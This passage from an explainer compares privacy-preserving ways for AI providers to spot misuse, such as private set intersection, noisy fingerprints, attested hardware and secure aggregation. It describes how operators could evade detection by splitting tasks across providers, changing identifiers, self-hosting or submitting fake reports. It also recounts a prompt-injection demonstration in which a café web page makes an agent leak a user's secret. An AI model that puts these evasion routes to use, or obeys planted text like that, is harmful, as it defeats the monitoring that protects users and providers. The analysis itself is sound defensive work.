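
A now knows which of its own customers are on B's list, and how long that list is. It can't test guesses against the other entries because it doesn't know *b*, but it could have put guesses on its own list at the start. If A had added a million phone numbers that don't belong to its customers, the protocol would have revealed which of them were on B's list. The companies would therefore have to limit the length of the lists and the number of runs, and preferably have an auditor check that the entries are real customers.

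### Two providers with two parts each

Take an invented task with five parts. Two providers record which parts each user has obtained, as Magnet does, and flag anyone who has at least three. One operator divides the work between them:

| Records | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Provider B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
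| Combined | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Neither provider flags the operator, although the combined record is well over the threshold. With private set intersection, they would learn only that they share a customer. They would then have to show each other that customer's rows, or use a second protocol that combines the rows in secret and reveals only whether the total is at least three.

All of this requires the operator's accounts at the two providers to share some identifying detail, such as a payment card number. If the operator used a different name, email address, card and network address at each provider, the intersection would contain no rows to combine.

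The providers can't solve this problem by comparing everyone's rows. Suppose each has 1,000 honest users who have obtained two of the parts, spread evenly over the ten possible pairs. A user at A and a user at B would together pass the threshold unless both had the same two parts, so 900,000 of the million possible combinations would pass.

The providers also have to decide whom to put on their lists. If they include only users with two or more parts of the task, the lists stay fairly short, but an operator who spreads the task over five providers, with one part at each, would be missed. Including everyone with a single part would catch that operator, but it would also tell competitors about many more of each other's honest customers. Some honest people would also pass the threshold, such as a programmer who uses two assistants for the same project.

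### Matching texts instead of accounts

An operator who changes every identifier may still reuse prompts. *BinaryShield* (2025) proposes a way for services to warn each other about prompt injections, texts written to hijack a model that reads them. A service converts a suspicious text into a fingerprint of ones and zeros that reflects its meaning, then randomly flips some of the bits before sharing it. The probability of keeping a bit follows the same formula as in randomised response.

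With a 1,000-bit fingerprint and ε = 2 for each bit, about 12% of the bits would flip. Two noisy copies of the same fingerprint would then differ in about 210 bits, while unrelated fingerprints would differ in about 500, so a service could easily recognise a match. But the privacy limit applies to each bit separately, and over the whole fingerprint ε adds up to as much as 2,000. The noise may make the text harder to reconstruct, but a limit that high guarantees practically no privacy.

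*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes having a language model compare several private lists and reveal only the entries they share, even if the wording differs. Without extra protection, the model leaked private entries in response to adversarial questions. With the protections on, three small models had F1 scores of about 0.64 to 0.69, where 1 means finding every shared entry and no others. The entries came from a dataset of encyclopedia topics, which should be easier to compare than disguised requests. A system with this error rate might help choose which texts to examine more closely, but it would be too unreliable a basis for accusing customers.

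### Running an agreed program on encrypted logs

Secure hardware offers a more flexible way to match. A processor sets aside an area of memory, known as a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't normally read. Two providers could use one like this:

1. They agree on a program that combines their records and outputs only the customers who pass the threshold.
2. The hardware loads the program and signs a fingerprint of it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. This is called attestation.
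3. Each provider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program.
4. If they match, the provider sends its encrypted logs and a key that only this program can use.

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google already uses this approach for counting in Recorder, its app for Pixel phones. The app uploads encrypted transcripts from users who have agreed to help improve the product. A small Gemma model inside the secure hardware sorts the transcripts into topics such as reminders or business meetings, and Google receives only noisy totals.

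Lagzdin and Ramage give the privacy limit as ε = 1 for each user. The technical paper by Cheu and colleagues applies the protection to each upload, which is equivalent only if a user contributes one upload. The scale is modest so far. Slides from a June 2026 talk, published by the computing association USENIX, describe batches of up to roughly 100,000 inputs and list models with more than 20 billion parameters as a challenge. Alibaba's distillation campaign alone would have filled about 30 such batches on its busiest day.

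The hardware can also leak information through side channels, which are indirect clues to what a program is processing. Cheu and colleagues list the length of encrypted data, the timing of programs and their patterns of memory access. Their system doesn't yet protect against these, and it assumes that the chip manufacturer isn't working with the company that runs the analysis. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to keep discovering new side channels, so they combine the hardware with secure aggregation. That way, a broken chip would not by itself expose anyone's answers.

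Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless. Somebody has to read the code, and if the public can read it, so can the people the program is meant to catch. Google largely avoids this problem when counting. Its developers can change the question they ask the model without a new review, because the noise limits what the totals reveal, whatever the question. Noise doesn't protect people in this way when a monitor flags individuals, so a changed question could extract anything about the person flagged.

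One response is to record everything that leaves the hardware. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system that must log the exact content, the recipient and the reason before it sends out any of a user's data. The user can inspect the log later, and the provider can't alter it unnoticed. In a demonstration, a web page about a café tricked an AI agent into sending out a user's secret. The agent's answer gave only the opening hours, but the log showed what it had sent. Logging slowed the agent's tasks by about 0.4%.

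This is a good check on a provider that might snoop, but it is poorly suited to catching operators, because an offender could read the log and learn about each alert. Shiina and colleagues also leave out combining data from several users, which a stateful monitor has to do.

### Which methods are in use

Most of these methods are in use for something, but very few for AI misuse:

| Method | Present use | Use against AI misuse |
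|---|---|---|
| Differentially private totals | Google's study of Gemini images and its Recorder app | Suggested by Liu and colleagues; no public example |
| Secure aggregation | Google's statistics from phones | Android's SafetyCore comes closest |
| Threshold reporting | Designed for app statistics | No public example |
| Private set intersection between AI providers | No public example | Only a possibility |
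| Noisy text fingerprints | Research prototype | Proposed for prompt injections |
| Secure hardware | Recorder; a pilot at OpenAI | Proposed |
| Automated review that gives staff only an alert's category and severity | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | In limited use |

SafetyCore is an Android service that helps protect people from unwanted content by checking it on their own phones. Gascón and Raykova say SafetyCore will use their system to measure how well its classifiers work without sending the content to Google. This is private counting for a safety purpose, but the classifiers look for harmful content reaching the phone's owner, not for the owner's misuse of a model.

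*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November OpenAI began letting a small group of business customers run its models in attested hardware, so that it can't see their prompts or the responses. If this becomes common, any monitoring of the customers who use it will have to run inside the hardware too.

### Self-hosting and false reports

None of these methods can make a hostile person report anything. Private set intersection compares lists of customers, and nobody has such a list for a self-hosted model. Secure hardware can prove which program is running, but operators can use an ordinary machine or ignore the request for proof. Differential privacy, secure aggregation and threshold reporting all start with data that devices send, and self-hosting users can switch reporting off. If reporting were more private, a larger share of honest users might leave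 it on, but that could make misuse look even rarer than it is.

Hostile users can also send false reports. If someone added 2,000 fake devices that all answer "yes" to the count of a million, secure aggregation would report a total of 2,200 instead of 200. Prio's proofs don't prevent this, because they show only that each answer is a 0 or a 1, not that it is true. Someone who wanted a model to look safer could add a million fake devices that answer "no", which would halve the apparent rate of fraud.

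Randomised response is even easier to distort, because the collector scales up the answers to correct for the noise. At ε = 1, each device that always answers "yes" adds about 1.6 to the estimate. At ε = 0.1 it adds about 10.5, so stronger privacy gives each such device more influence. In threshold reporting, an attacker can use fake devices to push a chosen value over the threshold. If the attacker picked a prompt that an honest company uses, other services might start searching for that company's requests.

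Differential privacy stops an attacker from using fake devices to isolate a real person's answer, but it doesn't make the total more accurate. A collector could accept one report per verified account or genuine phone, which would make fakes harder to create. This is realistic for a phone maker but much less so for the developer of an open-weight model, whose users may not have an account and can run the model on almost any device.

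Hosts are in a better position to use these methods because nobody would have to collect reports from users' own devices. A dozen hosts could agree on a list of misuse categories and use secure aggregation to publish the total number of accounts they had caught in each, without revealing any one host's figures to its competitors. The totals would still depend on how hard each host had looked, and a host with no monitoring could truthfully report zero.
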